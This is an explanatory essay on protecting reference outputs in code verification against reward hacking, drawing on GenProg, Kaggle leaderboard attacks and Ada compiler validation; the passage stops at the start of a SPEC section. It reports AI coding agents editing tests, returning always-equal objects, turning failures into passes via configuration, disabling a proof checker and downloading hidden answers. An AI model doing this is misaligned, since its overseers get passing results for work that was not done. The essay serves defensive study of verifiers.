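# Tamper-resistant reference outputs as protection against reward hacking in code verification

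## What a reference check is and what write protection guarantees

A reference check tests a piece of code by running it and comparing its output with an answer from another source. That answer may be stored in a file, or it may come from another program that the tester trusts or from a copy of the same software that somebody else built. A computer can run thousands of these checks overnight, and nobody has to read the code. Teachers grade programming exercises this way, compiler vendors use the method to show that their products follow a language standard, and developers of AI coding systems use it to measure their models and to train them, rewarding code that passes.

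The producer of the code under test may be a person, a company, a search algorithm or an AI model. Some producers try thousands of candidates and keep whatever scores well, a process that will exploit any route it finds to a high score, including routes the tester left open by accident. Researchers call it reward hacking when a producer scores well on a check without doing the task it was meant to measure. One of the crudest routes is to change the expected answer. An evolutionary search for program repairs once deleted the files that held the expected output, and coding models have edited the tests they had to pass. The natural remedy is to keep the reference output where the producer has no write access. A short logical argument shows that this closes that route completely, but several others remain open.

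### The parts of a verifier

Suppose the producer has to write a function that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order. The tester picks three inputs and writes the right answer beside each: [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3], [9, 4, 7, 4] should give [4, 4, 7, 9], and the empty list should give the empty list. These right answers are the reference outputs. A small program runs the submitted function on each input and passes the result to a comparator, which decides whether it matches the reference output. For sorted lists, a match means equality, element by element. For numerical work, the comparator usually allows a tolerance, since two correct ways of adding the same decimals can give results that differ in the last digits. The test inputs, the reference outputs, the comparator, the program that runs the tests and the recorded verdict make up the verifier.

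Write P for the submitted program, x_i for the i-th input, y_i for its reference output, and C for the comparator, which returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The rule is then:

accept P if C(P(x_i), y_i) = 1 for every test i.

Write protection means something different for each kind of reference. A stored output is a file written before the test, like the three answers above, and the tester protects it by keeping it out of the producer's reach. A reference implementation is a trusted program R that computes the answers while the test runs, so that y_i = R(x_i). It lets the tester draw new inputs at will, but the tester must protect the program, the libraries it calls, and the memory where it leaves its results. A rebuilt binary is an executable file that a second party compiles independently from the same source code and that is compared bit by bit with the first party's binary. The second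 party protects it by controlling its own build. If the two files match, this is evidence that nobody altered either one between source and executable, but not that the source code is good.

The question of where y comes from is an old one in software testing, known as the test oracle problem: given an input, how does a tester tell right behaviour from wrong? *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the research. It defines a test oracle as a predicate that accepts or rejects what a program did, and judges oracles against an imaginary "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if it never accepts wrong behaviour and complete if it never rejects right behaviour, and in general no oracle is both. The survey treats reference implementations as pseudo-oracles, independently written versions of the same program, which Davis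 and Weyuker proposed for programs whose answers nobody knows in advance. Regression testing uses the previous version of a program as the reference for the next one, on the assumption that the old version was right. The survey also credits Alan Turing with first seeing the need to separate the tester from the developer. It concentrates on the sources of right answers and the effort of obtaining them, and its definitions assume that the program under test does not interfere with the oracle.

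### The fixed-set argument

Drop that assumption, and the case for write protection goes as follows.

1. Let A be the set of all programs that the rule accepts. Membership of A depends on the inputs x, the reference outputs y and the comparator C, and on nothing else.
2. If the producer can change none of these, A is the same set when the producer finishes as it was before the producer began.
3. If the verifier also records its verdicts faithfully, a program receives a pass exactly when it belongs to A.
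4. Optimisation, whether by a programmer, a genetic algorithm or a model in training, is a way of choosing which program to submit. However much computing power goes into the choice, it ends either at a member of A or at a fail.

Optimisation can therefore choose within A but cannot enlarge it. Now let the producer write to y. It can submit any program P and set each y_i to P(x_i). Every reasonable comparator accepts two identical outputs, so every program that runs to the end and gives the same output each time can pass, and A has grown to take in all of them. Five candidate sorting functions show the difference:

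| Submitted function | Correct? | Answers protected | Answers writable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the numbers | yes | passes | can pass |
| Sorts the numbers as text, so that 10 comes before 9 | no | passes | can pass |
| Looks up the three test inputs in a table, returns any other list unchanged | no | passes | can pass |
| Sorts, but drops repeated numbers | no | fails on [9, 4, 7, 4] | can pass |
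| Returns every list unchanged | no | fails on two tests | can pass |

A producer that gets the last function through by overwriting the stored answers is tampering, which is reward hacking that alters part of the verifier. The lookup table is an example of special-casing, in which code recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers only for them. It leaves the verifier unchanged and exploits the worthless program that A already contained. The function that sorts numbers as text involves no hacking. Its author may have made an honest mistake that the three tests miss because they use only single digits.

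Tampering and special-casing need different remedies. Code that passed only because of tampering will fail when it is graded again with a clean copy of the verifier. *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses this kind of control in a training method for coding agents. The evaluator applies only the submitted source changes in a fresh environment and adds the withheld tests there, so edits to visible tests cannot carry over. A special-cased program will still pass every regrading on the same inputs, and only inputs that its producer has not seen will expose it.

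*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. It separates tampering with the reward process from "gaming", in which an agent collects a badly designed reward without interfering with how it is computed. The paper models the situation as a graph whose arrows stand for causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence a quantity for the sake of reward only if that quantity lies on a directed path from the agent's actions to the reward. Most of the paper's remedies redesign the agent's objective so that no such path remains. Write-protecting the reference is a simpler way to remove an arrow, because if no action can change y, no plan can raise the score by changing y. The paper notes that such graphs can rule out an incentive but cannot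 prove that one exists. It also treats separately the case in which the agent leaves the reward function alone and falsifies its input, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The counterpart in code verification is a forged test result, which protecting y does not prevent.

The argument has two limits. First, it treats P(x_i) as one definite output. A program whose output varies between runs passes with some probability, so a producer with unlimited submissions can keep submitting it until it passes. Second, the odds of finding a wrong program in A can change even though the set is fixed. If A contains wrong programs that are easier to find than right ones, a stronger search may find a wrong one sooner.

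### What write protection leaves open

For a pass to mean that the program does its job, five further conditions have to hold.

1. The comparator and the verdict need the same protection as the reference. Many verifiers for Python code use pytest, a test runner that loads the submitted files into its own process. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes what follows from this. A submission can return an object whose equality operation always evaluates to true, so that the comparison succeeds whatever the stored answer is. It can include a configuration file that turns failures into passes in the report. Neither trick touches y. The stricter evaluator in the same work runs the submission in a separate process, calls the function and compares the returned value with the expected output as plain text. Separation alone may not suffice, however.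 Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, report on a task in Lean, a language in which a small trusted core, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. The verifier was isolated and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the agent's submitted source contained a setting that switched the kernel check off, and a false proof received full marks.

2. The producer must be unable to read the answers or predict the inputs. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, give the example of a task that asks an agent to extend a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" yields "ace". An agent that finds "ace" in the tests can return that value without building the feature. Read protection and write protection are separate matters, as Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, showed with scripted attacks on machine-learning tasks,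 in 120 runs per setting for each of two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen. With the evaluation code locked, tampering never succeeded and reading the held-out data always did. With the data locked and the code open, the results were the reverse, and only both locks together stopped both attacks. Where a test suite is already public, the tester can change it: *Multi-step SWE* (2026) adds altered versions of official tests, whose expected outputs the agent has never seen.

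3. The tests have to cover the behaviour that matters. The text-sorting function would fail on [10, 9], and nobody tried [10, 9]. The same thing happens on programming-contest websites, whose hidden tests serve as the working definition of a correct solution. According to *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), a solution can pass every official test and still fail on a legal input that the suite never tries.

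4. The reference has to be right. If the tester had written [4, 7, 9] as the answer for [9, 4, 7, 4], the correct function would fail and the one that drops repeated numbers would pass. Write protection then preserves the error along with everything else. Mistakes of this sort do get into real test suites. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, describes tests in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that have typographical errors written into their expected output, so that a solution with correct spelling would fail.

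5. The submitted code has to compute the output itself, by means that the task permits. A "sorting function" that quietly calls the reference implementation gives right answers on every input, hidden ones included. In another case from Zheng and colleagues, the task was to work out which records in a telecom data set belonged to the same entity. The agent found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. All ten tests passed. Nobody had altered the reference and the comparison was accurate, but a comparison of outputs cannot show where an output came from.

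*The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen Team's automated review of attempts by its model Qwen-Turbo to repair software. The review found tampering with the expected results in 3.7% of attempts, tampering with the surrounding test machinery in 8.3%, and code fitted to visible tests in 30%. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it. Attempts that tampered with the test machinery passed 41% of the time, compared with an average of 60%. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, but 72% of those passed. The correlations are weak, and a model may tamper mainly on tasks it cannot solve, so the figures do not show that tampering lowers the chance of a pass. They do suggest that copying a solution was more effective than tampering with the test machinery in this environment.

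### How wrong programs survive a long search

The coverage condition becomes harder to meet as the producer tries more candidates. A program that gives a wrong output on 5% of all inputs has a 0.95 probability of passing a test on one randomly drawn input, and a probability of 0.95^100, about 0.6%, of passing 100 such tests. If a programmer submits only one program, passing all 100 tests is therefore strong evidence against an error rate that high.

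If a search procedure generates and submits 1,000 such programs with independent errors, on average about six will pass (1,000 × 0.006), and the chance that at least one passes is above 99%. This requires no tampering or special-casing, and it can happen even if the tests are completely secret.

The reliability of a pass therefore depends on how many candidates were tested. Suppose that one of the 1,000 programs is correct and the other 999 are wrong on 5% of inputs. About seven programs pass, including the correct one. A program picked at random from those that passed has about a one in seven chance of being correct, even though each wrong candidate had a 99.4% chance of failing.

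Running more random tests reduces the number of wrong programs that pass. With N candidates, an error rate of e and n random tests, the expected number is N(1 − e)^n. At a 5% error rate, going from 100 tests to 200 lowers this number for 1,000 candidates from about six to about 0.04. Every tenfold increase in candidates then requires about 45 more tests to keep the expected number of false passes constant, so the tester can keep up with quite large searches. Extra tests help much less when errors are rare. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes 100 random tests about 90% of the time, even without any selection among candidates.

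Candidates from one search tend to share their mistakes, so treating them as independent is optimistic. If all 1,000 programs fail on the same inputs, the average number of false passes is still six, but there is a 0.6% chance that every program passes and a 99.4% chance that none does. Test writers also do better than drawing inputs at random. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* evaluated tests that AI agents wrote from the problem statement and one correct solution, running them on submissions that the official judge had rejected. The agents' suites came within 1.7 percentage points of the official tests' detection rate, whereas the same number of random inputs fell 10.9 points short.

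### How feedback reveals hidden answers

So far, the candidates have not depended on the verdicts. A producer that is allowed to submit repeatedly can do better by using each verdict to design its next submission, and so learn answers that it can neither read nor write.

In a variant of the exercise, the function has to report whether a list is already in order. The producer knows the 100 test inputs but not the yes-or-no answers, and submits a function that always returns "yes". If the verifier reports a result for every test, the producer learns all the answers, because the answer is yes for each test it passed and no for each test it failed. A second submission with a lookup table then passes all 100. The original sorting exercise takes longer, but not by much. Five different numbers have 120 possible arrangements, so a producer that applies one arrangement to every test list per submission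 knows all the answers after at most 119 submissions, however many tests there are.

A less detailed report leaks less information. On 100 tests, a separate verdict for each test can carry up to 100 bits per submission, a total score carries fewer than seven, and a single overall pass or fail carries at most one. A total score still lets a submitter recover the answers, only more slowly, by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls. Recovering 100 yes-or-no answers this way takes about 100 submissions.

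Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, carried out an attack of this kind on a real competition. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, had asked entrants to sort 512 cervical scans into three categories. Entrants submitted a probability for each category of each scan. After each submission, Kaggle reported one number, the log-loss, which is the average over all scans of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right category. An attacker can choose the probabilities so that every possible set of right answers produces a different score. Whitehill's smallest example has two scans. The submission gives the first two categories probabilities of e^−2 and e^−1 for the first scan, and e^−8 and e^−4 for the second, with the remainder going to the third category. If the score is 3, the right answers must be the first category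 for the first scan and the second category for the second scan, because (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and none of the other eight combinations gives that average.

In the contest, Whitehill worked on up to six scans at a time, which gave at most 3^6 = 729 combinations. He assigned each scan he had not yet worked out a probability of one third per category, so that it added a known constant to the score. After 98 rounds he had all 512 answers, a log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 entrants, without training a classifier. The answer file stayed secure throughout. He dropped to 225th when the organisers computed the final ranking on a larger set of scans, three quarters of which had never been used for feedback. He advises organisers to evaluate contestants only on data never used for feedback.

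Even random submissions can inflate an attacker's score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analysed a producer that submits k sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that score at least as well as chance, and combines them by majority vote. On n hidden answers, the combined guess beats chance by an amount on the order of √(k/n), so four times as many submissions roughly double the advantage. On fresh data, however, the combined guess does no better than chance.

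Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, releases a new score only when a submission beats the producer's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a suitable margin, the error in the published best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, even if each submission builds on all earlier replies. The protection weakens when there are few hidden answers. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a step-by-step attack that can severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard on small samples, because each new best score it releases still reveals information about the hidden data.

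## Evolved program repairs that deleted their target files

Whitehill built his attack on Kaggle around the scoring formula. A search with no description of its own scoring can also defeat a verifier. This happened in the early years of automatic program repair with GenProg, a tool that Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues introduced in 2009. GenProg repairs bugs in C programs by imitating biological evolution.

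### How GenProg searches for a repair

GenProg needs the source code of the faulty program and a set of tests. The program passes the positive tests, which check behaviour that a repair must keep, and fails the negative tests because of the bug. In *GenProg* (2012), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe the search as follows.

1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. A statement that only the negative test reaches gets a weight of 1, and one that the positive tests reach as well gets a weight of 0.01 or zero. Statements that the negative test never reaches stay as they are.
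2. GenProg creates 40 variants of the program by mutation, mostly at the heavily weighted statements. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another one after it, or swaps the two. GenProg never writes new statements. Its developers assumed that a program that mishandles a case in one place probably handles a similar case properly elsewhere.
3. GenProg compiles each variant, runs it on the tests and computes its fitness: 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed). A variant that does not compile scores zero.
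4. Variants with high fitness have a better chance of entering the next generation. GenProg pairs them, cuts both lists of statements at the same point, exchanges everything after the cut, and mutates the results.
5. The search ends when a variant passes every test, or after ten generations. GenProg then removes every edit that the variant does not need in order to pass.

One of the first subjects was nullhttpd, a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, recalls that the team began with five positive tests, such as fetching the index page. GenProg removed the POST feature. By the formula above, the original server scores 5 and the server without POST scores 15, the maximum. Adding a sixth positive test that sends a legitimate POST request raises the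 maximum to 16, while the server without POST still scores 15. Weimer reports that a sixth test led to a good repair. The published repair sends POST data through another part of the server, which already checked the length of the request.

### The missing reference

GenProg's developers also tried evolving assembly code, the low-level instructions into which a compiler translates a program. A variant's fitness rose as its output got closer to a target output stored in a text file. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that after several generations, many variants with perfect scores appeared at once. The researchers inspected them and found that the programs were still broken. One variant had deleted all the target files when it ran, and from then on the test function gave perfect scores to that variant and all its peers.

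Weimer's slides give a shorter version, in which the winning program deleted the trusted output file and printed nothing. The two accounts are not independent, since Weimer and Forrest are among the many co-authors of the 2018 collection. The collection is good evidence that the deletion happened, but it can't be used to estimate how often such things happen, because it is a selection of the best stories from 90 submissions.

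Neither account reproduces the test script, so readers can only infer why a missing file counted as a perfect match. The script computed a difference d between the output P(x) and the reference y, and d = 0 earned the best score. Once y was gone, d had no meaningful value, but the script still returned a value. If it read a missing file as empty text, a program that printed nothing would match exactly, which fits Weimer's version. The peers' perfect scores suggest a cruder fault, because some peers presumably still printed something. For example, the script may have counted the lines on which the two files differed. A comparison tool that cannot open one of the files reports an error and lists no differing lines, so the count would be zero.

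On either reading, the variants had permission to delete the files, and the script turned an error into the best possible score. Correcting either fault would have prevented the false passes, but removing the permission protects the files, while fixing the script keeps an error from counting as a success.

Write protection prevents a variant from deleting the target files or overwriting them with its own output, so the fixed-set argument applies again. On Unix-like systems, the protection must also cover the directory that contains the files, because the directory's permissions determine whether they can be deleted. Marking only the files as read-only would not have prevented the deletion.

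Treating a missing reference as a failure takes one extra line in the script. The deletion would then have made every later variant fail, and the researchers would have noticed that the search had stopped working. A careful verifier needs both this rule and write protection. The rule catches the tester's mistakes, such as a mistyped file name, which write protection does not, but it misses a variant that replaces the target with its own output, since the file is still there.

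A third measure, giving each test run a fresh copy of the target files, would have confined the deletion to a single variant. The other variants benefited only because all the variants shared one set of files.

GenProg had no representation of the test script or of what the target files were for. It rearranged instructions and ran the result, which could do anything to the disk that its instructions and permissions allowed. Selection may not even have favoured the variant that deleted the files. If every variant tested afterwards received the same perfect score, that variant had no advantage over them, and one accidental deletion was enough to corrupt the search. Tampering therefore requires no intent or understanding of the check, so a tester who protects the reference only from producers suspected of cheating will miss cases like this one.

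Weimer lists other accidents from the same project. Evolved programs killed the shell that had launched them. Some allocated memory until the operating system began killing processes, including GenProg. Others emailed the developers so often that Amazon, which rented out the computers, sent a spam warning. None of this had any obvious benefit for the score. The 2012 description of GenProg recommends running the tests in a virtual machine or similar sandbox "for full safety".

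### The sorting program that returned nothing

Lehman and colleagues describe a second GenProg case that looks similar but needs a different remedy. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.

The tests checked that no number in the output was larger than the one after it. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so it passed. The verifier contained no stored answers, and write-protecting its files would not have changed the result, because the unmodified tests accepted the useless program.

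A comparison with stored answers would have rejected the empty list, since it does not equal [1, 2, 3]. So would a check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Together with correct order, this property defines sorting completely, and a tester can check both on any input without knowing the answer in advance. Weimer comments that more tests yield a better repair, but that is true only if the new tests check something other than order, because an empty list counts as sorted whatever the input.

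Programmers write tests like these because they expect their colleagues to be reasonable. The University of Michigan lecture slides *Automated Program Repair* make this point about human-written test suites in general. Weimer advises testers to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass. Asking this would have quickly exposed the flaw in the sorting tests. It would probably have missed the fault in the other experiment, because an empty program leaves the target files in place and then fails the comparison.

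### Exit codes and a test script run by the patched program

Weak tests also affected the largest early evaluation of GenProg, on a much bigger scale. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) collected 105 bugs from eight open-source C programs with 10,193 tests. It reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the bugs and that each successful repair cost an average of $7.32 in rented computing.

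Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches. They applied each one, recompiled the program, ran it on the original test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 of the 414 patches gave correct outputs on all the inputs, and 37 of the 55 bugs had no such patch.

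Much of the discrepancy came from libtiff, an image-processing library. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only the exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it finishes, which is conventionally zero if no error occurred. A patched tool that returned zero could therefore pass even if it wrote a ruined image or none at all. GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches on this basis, and 137 of them gave wrong output on the test inputs. According to Qi and colleagues, libtiff's own developers wrote these scripts. As with the sorting program, there was no reference output to protect.

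The fault in the tests for PHP, a programming language for websites, was closer to tampering. The bugs were in the PHP interpreter, the program that executes PHP code, and the script that ran the tests was also written in PHP. GenProg's test harness ran that script with the newly patched interpreter, so a patch could change the behaviour of the test script as well as the behaviour being tested. Some patches caused the script to report success after a test had failed.

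The harness could also count a crash as success because it checked only the upper eight bits of the process's exit status. Those bits hold the exit code and are zero after a crash, which the lower bits record. Weimer had already described this fault in 2013, with the example of a GenProg "fix" that always crashes. Only 29 of the PHP patches gave correct outputs, and they covered 5 of the 28 PHP bugs in the original count. Read-only expected outputs would not have helped, because the producer's code partly determined the verdict.

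### Two definitions of "repaired"

Qi and colleagues then examined the 110 surviving patches by hand and judged 5 of them correct, which left 2 of the 105 bugs correctly repaired. The number of bugs counted as repaired therefore fell from 55 to 2 in two steps. They add that 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes in functionality, not bugs.

| Criterion | Patches | Bugs (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| The original test harness accepted the patch | 414 | 55 |
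| The patched program gives correct output on every test input | 110 | 18 |
| The patch removes the bug | 5 | 2 |

GenProg's developers defined a repair as a patch that makes the program pass a given set of tests. They took this definition from earlier work by Martin Rinard and colleagues, and Rinard also co-authored Qi and colleagues' critique of GenProg. The critique calls a patch "plausible" if it gives correct output on all the test inputs, and "correct" only if it eliminates the defect. The patches judged correct had the same effect as the fixes written by the programs' own developers.

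The disagreement over definitions explains only the second drop, from 18 to 2. The larger first drop came from faults in the verifier, since those patches gave wrong answers on inputs already in the tests.

In 104 of the 110 plausible patches, the whole change was equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to leaving a function or the program early. The incorrect patches typically passed because only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature satisfied the suite. To test how well deletion alone works, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove or skip code. With corrected test scripts, Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3, slightly more than GenProg on both counts.

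They also reran GenProg on the bugs for which it had produced wrong patches, using repaired scripts and new tests that those patches fail. It found 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. GenProg could find a good repair for the web server once the tests were strict enough, but there may be no rearrangement of existing statements that fixes these other bugs. Better tests can reject wrong programs, but the search must still be able to construct a correct one.

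The second drop also appears outside GenProg's C benchmark. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) ran three repair tools, including Java versions of GenProg and Kali, on 224 bugs. The tools found patches that passed the tests for 47 bugs, and the researchers judged 9 of those bugs correctly repaired. They left 12 of the 84 patches undecided because they lacked the expertise to judge them. Smith, Barr and colleagues, including Claire Le Goues of the GenProg team, criticised earlier evaluations for judging repairs with the same tests used to produce them.

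*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective from the GenProg team, accepts that tests are only partial specifications. It notes that researchers now define "correct" differently, usually by manually comparing a repair with the gold patch, the human-written fix that a benchmark treats as right. It argues that this standard is probably too strict. Its example is a repair to OpenLDAP, a directory server, that removed a faulty loop but limited the server to 127 kinds of request tag. Only about 30 are defined, so users would notice no difference. In another trial, a patch closed a security hole in PHP by disabling one kind of text replacement, with no statistically detectable effect on recorded web traffic.

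These examples show that deleting code can be a reasonable repair, and that whether it is acceptable depends on how people use the program. They address the second drop, from 18 bugs to 2, but the retrospective does not discuss the exit-code tests or the PHP harness. Even for the second drop, the examples are only a partial answer. Qi and colleagues wrote a test exposing the fault in each GenProg patch they judged plausible but wrong, so they did not reject patches merely for differing from the developers' fixes. One libtiff patch removed a check for oversized numbers, which reopened a known vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run their own code.

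## Ada compiler validation and the SPEC ruling on Intel's compiler

The tests in the GenProg evaluation came from each project's own developers, and the harness let some patched programs influence their own verdicts. In the 1980s, the United States Department of Defense had compilers tested under stricter rules. It wanted software in its new language, Ada, to run on any supplier's computer, so every compiler had to follow the published Ada standard. Outside testers checked this with an official suite, the Ada Compiler Validation Capability (ACVC). Vendors could run the tests in advance but could not change them. Here the producer is the compiler vendor, the code under test is the compiler, and every test input is an Ada program.

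### Legal and illegal test programs

The Ada Validation Facility, an office at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, directed many of these tests. The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1986) on a compiler from IBM describes six classes of test:

| Class | Test program | What counts as a pass | Tests | Passed by IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Legal, without checks on its results | It compiles, runs and prints a message | 68 | 66 |
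| B | Contains illegal code | The compiler reports every error | 828 | 820 |
| C | Legal, checks its own results | It prints PASSED | 1,332 | 996 |
| D | Strains a capacity, such as the depth of nested loops | It prints PASSED | 17 | 16 |
| E | Uses features that the standard lets a compiler reject | It prints PASSED, or the compiler rejects it for a permitted reason | 11 | 9 |
| L | Separately compiled parts that do not fit together | An error appears before the program starts | 23 | 21 |

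IBM's compiler failed none of the tests. Those missing from the last column either did not apply to it or contained mistakes.

More than a third of the suite consists of illegal programs. If every program were legal, a compiler that never reported an error could pass. The class B tests prevent this, but a person has to read the compiler's listing and match its messages to the errors in the program. Compilers often fail to recover from one error and miss the next. The testers then split the program into smaller ones until the compiler has found every error or each piece contains only one. They did this for eight class B tests of IBM's compiler.

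In a class C test, the reference output is part of the test program. The program computes a result, compares it with the value its author expected, and calls a shared package named REPORT to print the verdict. The compiler under test translates the whole program, including the comparison, so a faulty compiler could mistranslate the check as well as the feature it checks. The PHP harness had the same problem. The Ada validation procedure partly addresses it by first running a separate set of programs that exercise REPORT. People examine the messages, and validation does not go ahead if the package misbehaves. This catches a compiler that breaks REPORT but would miss one that mistranslates a single comparison in a single test.

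### IBM's validation in April 1986

IBM first ran version 1.7 of the suite itself and sent in results showing a pass on every applicable test. A validation team then took the suite to San Diego on magnetic tape, loaded it onto an IBM mainframe, and compiled and ran the tests from 26 to 29 April 1986. IBM supplied the command scripts for this, and the team reviewed them. The team recorded the output, listings and logs on tape for the facility's archive.

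Version 1.7 contained 2,279 tests. The facility excluded 16 that it knew to be wrong and 278 that needed more floating-point precision than the compiler's six digits. This left 1,985 potentially applicable tests. Another 57 turned out not to apply, for instance because IBM's operating system does not allow empty files. The compiler passed the remaining 1,928.

The verifier could therefore rule a test inapplicable as well as passed or failed. The producer's design decisions affected how many tests were inapplicable, because a compiler with fewer optional features faced fewer tests. The Ada standard allows such omissions, and the facility listed each inapplicable test with its reason, so a buyer could see what was missing. But two compilers that had each passed "all applicable tests" may not have passed the same tests.

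Because an outside team controlled the suite, IBM could not edit a test or an expected value, or decide on its own that a test was faulty. The team brought its own copy and filled in the details specific to IBM's product, such as the maximum line length, before writing the tape. Somebody needs the authority to withdraw tests, because some are faulty. Of the 16 withdrawn tests, one contained incorrect expected values and another assumed that two concurrent tasks would run in a particular order, which the standard leaves open. A correct compiler could have failed either of them. The problem grew with the next version of the language. The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1995), on a compiler from the company Intermetrics, has 313 entries in its list of withdrawn tests.

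The suite was not secret, however. IBM had already run the same tests and could have corrected any fault they exposed before the team arrived. The perfect score therefore shows that the compiler handles these 1,928 programs correctly, but it does not limit how often the compiler might mishandle others. If the tests had been a random sample of Ada programs that IBM had never seen, a perfect score would have shown, with 95% confidence, that the compiler mishandled fewer than about 0.16% of such programs, since (1 − 0.0016)^1928 is about 0.05.

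One fault got through because no test checked for it. The Ada standard allows a compiler to offer an integer type called LONG_INTEGER with a substantially longer range than INTEGER, but IBM's compiler gave both types the same range. The fault came to light only after the testing, when somebody reviewed a draft of the report. The certification authorities validated the compiler anyway, because they considered the fault superficial and had learned of it late, but they recommended removing the type. Five of the 1,928 passes came from tests that use LONG_INTEGER, so those tests would become inapplicable once IBM removed it.

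### Missing tests and bugs in validated compilers

LONG_INTEGER was one gap among many. John Goodenough, who helped build the suite, discussed its limits in *Ada compiler validation*, a paper for a 1986 workshop. Jacky (1988), in a post to the Usenet group comp.lang.ada, quotes his estimate that version 1.8, with 2,400 programs, needed about 1,400 more "just to cover all aspects of the language adequately." By that estimate, the suite had a little over 60% of the tests it needed. Nyberg (1988), in *The DoD Ada validation suite*, relayed a trade newspaper's report that version 1.10 covered about 75% of the intended test objectives. Because one figure counts programs and the other counts objectives, they give only a rough idea of progress.

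Users noticed the gaps. Jacky was replying to Dale Worley, who wrote that he kept finding differences between validated compilers, and that one or the other turned out to deviate from the language's reference manual. In a 1996 exchange with Dewar in the same group, John McCabe, who wrote control software for satellite instruments, said that his validated compiler had a disturbing number of faults in basic language handling and that new releases seemed to add more bugs than they fixed. He had paid $40,000 for the development kit. These are individual complaints, and McCabe's compiler was a version for a military processor with very few users, so they are weak evidence of how common such bugs were, but they do show that validated compilers could still get ordinary Ada wrong.

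Robert Dewar, whose company developed the Ada compiler GNAT, replied that McCabe expected too much. He said a vendor that passed had implemented the whole language without significant gaps, and the tested parts accurately. No finite suite could do more, because Ada lets loops nest to any depth, and a compiler might handle every depth from 1 to 1,000 and still fail at 1,001. The suite also did not measure performance. Dewar said the validation of Ada/Ed, an executable definition of the language, should have made it clear that a validated product might not be usable in practice.

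Dewar had an interest in the answer, as a vendor and a defender of the suite, but he conceded that, if forced to choose, he would have valued GNAT's record with thousands of users above its validation certificate. GNAT's own regression tests, which check that old bugs have not returned, already outnumbered the tests in the official suite by a considerable factor. However, he also reported that version 2.0 of the suite had exposed problems in GNAT that all those users had missed. A systematic suite covers language features that few people use, while heavy use exercises combinations of features that no test author included. Later researchers also tested compilers with randomly generated programs.

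McCabe's strongest point was about the word "validation". To him, it meant that the compiler could translate any legal program, and he thought an examination that could not establish this needed another name. The facility's reports did state the limit. The 1995 report warns that a validated compiler may still depart from the standard in other ways.

### Tests that the compiler optimised away

An optimising compiler can also remove the operation that a test is meant to check. Suppose that a class C program adds 2 and 3 and prints FAILED if the sum is not 5. The compiler can do the addition during translation, determine that the comparison always succeeds, and produce a program that prints PASSED without adding anything. This matters most when the compiler runs on one computer and its output on another, because the test is supposed to exercise addition on the second machine. Intermetrics' compiler,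 for example, ran on a workstation and produced code for a Raytheon weapons-control computer.

The Ada standard allows this optimisation, and a compiler that passes a test this way is not cheating. To prevent it, the suite uses identity functions in its REPORT package, which return whatever number they receive. If a program adds 2 to the result of such a function applied to 3, a compiler that does not analyse the function's body cannot compute the sum in advance and has to leave the addition in the program. This defence may stop working as compilers improve. According to Nyberg, version 1.10 included 27 tests rewritten "to prevent optimization of the function being tested". Before the rewrite, the reference values in those tests were intact, but the tests no longer tested the features named in their titles.

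None of these accounts describes a vendor special-casing the suite. Worley and McCabe complained about ordinary bugs, Goodenough wrote about missing tests, and the 27 rewritten tests concerned legitimate optimisation. The procedure had only a weak defence against special-casing, because vendors knew the inputs and the authorities relied partly on the vendor's word. IBM, for example, stated that it had made no deliberate extensions to the language. By 1995, vendors signed a declaration that they knew of no deliberate deviations from the standard apart from omitted features. The best source for a documented case of a compiler using advance knowledge of a public test is a speed benchmark.

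### How SPEC checks a run

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit organisation whose members include most large makers of processors and servers. Buyers of servers use its SPEC CPU benchmarks to compare machines. The 2017 edition contains 43 benchmarks, largely derived from real applications, and SPEC (2020) sets out in its rules how a run works:

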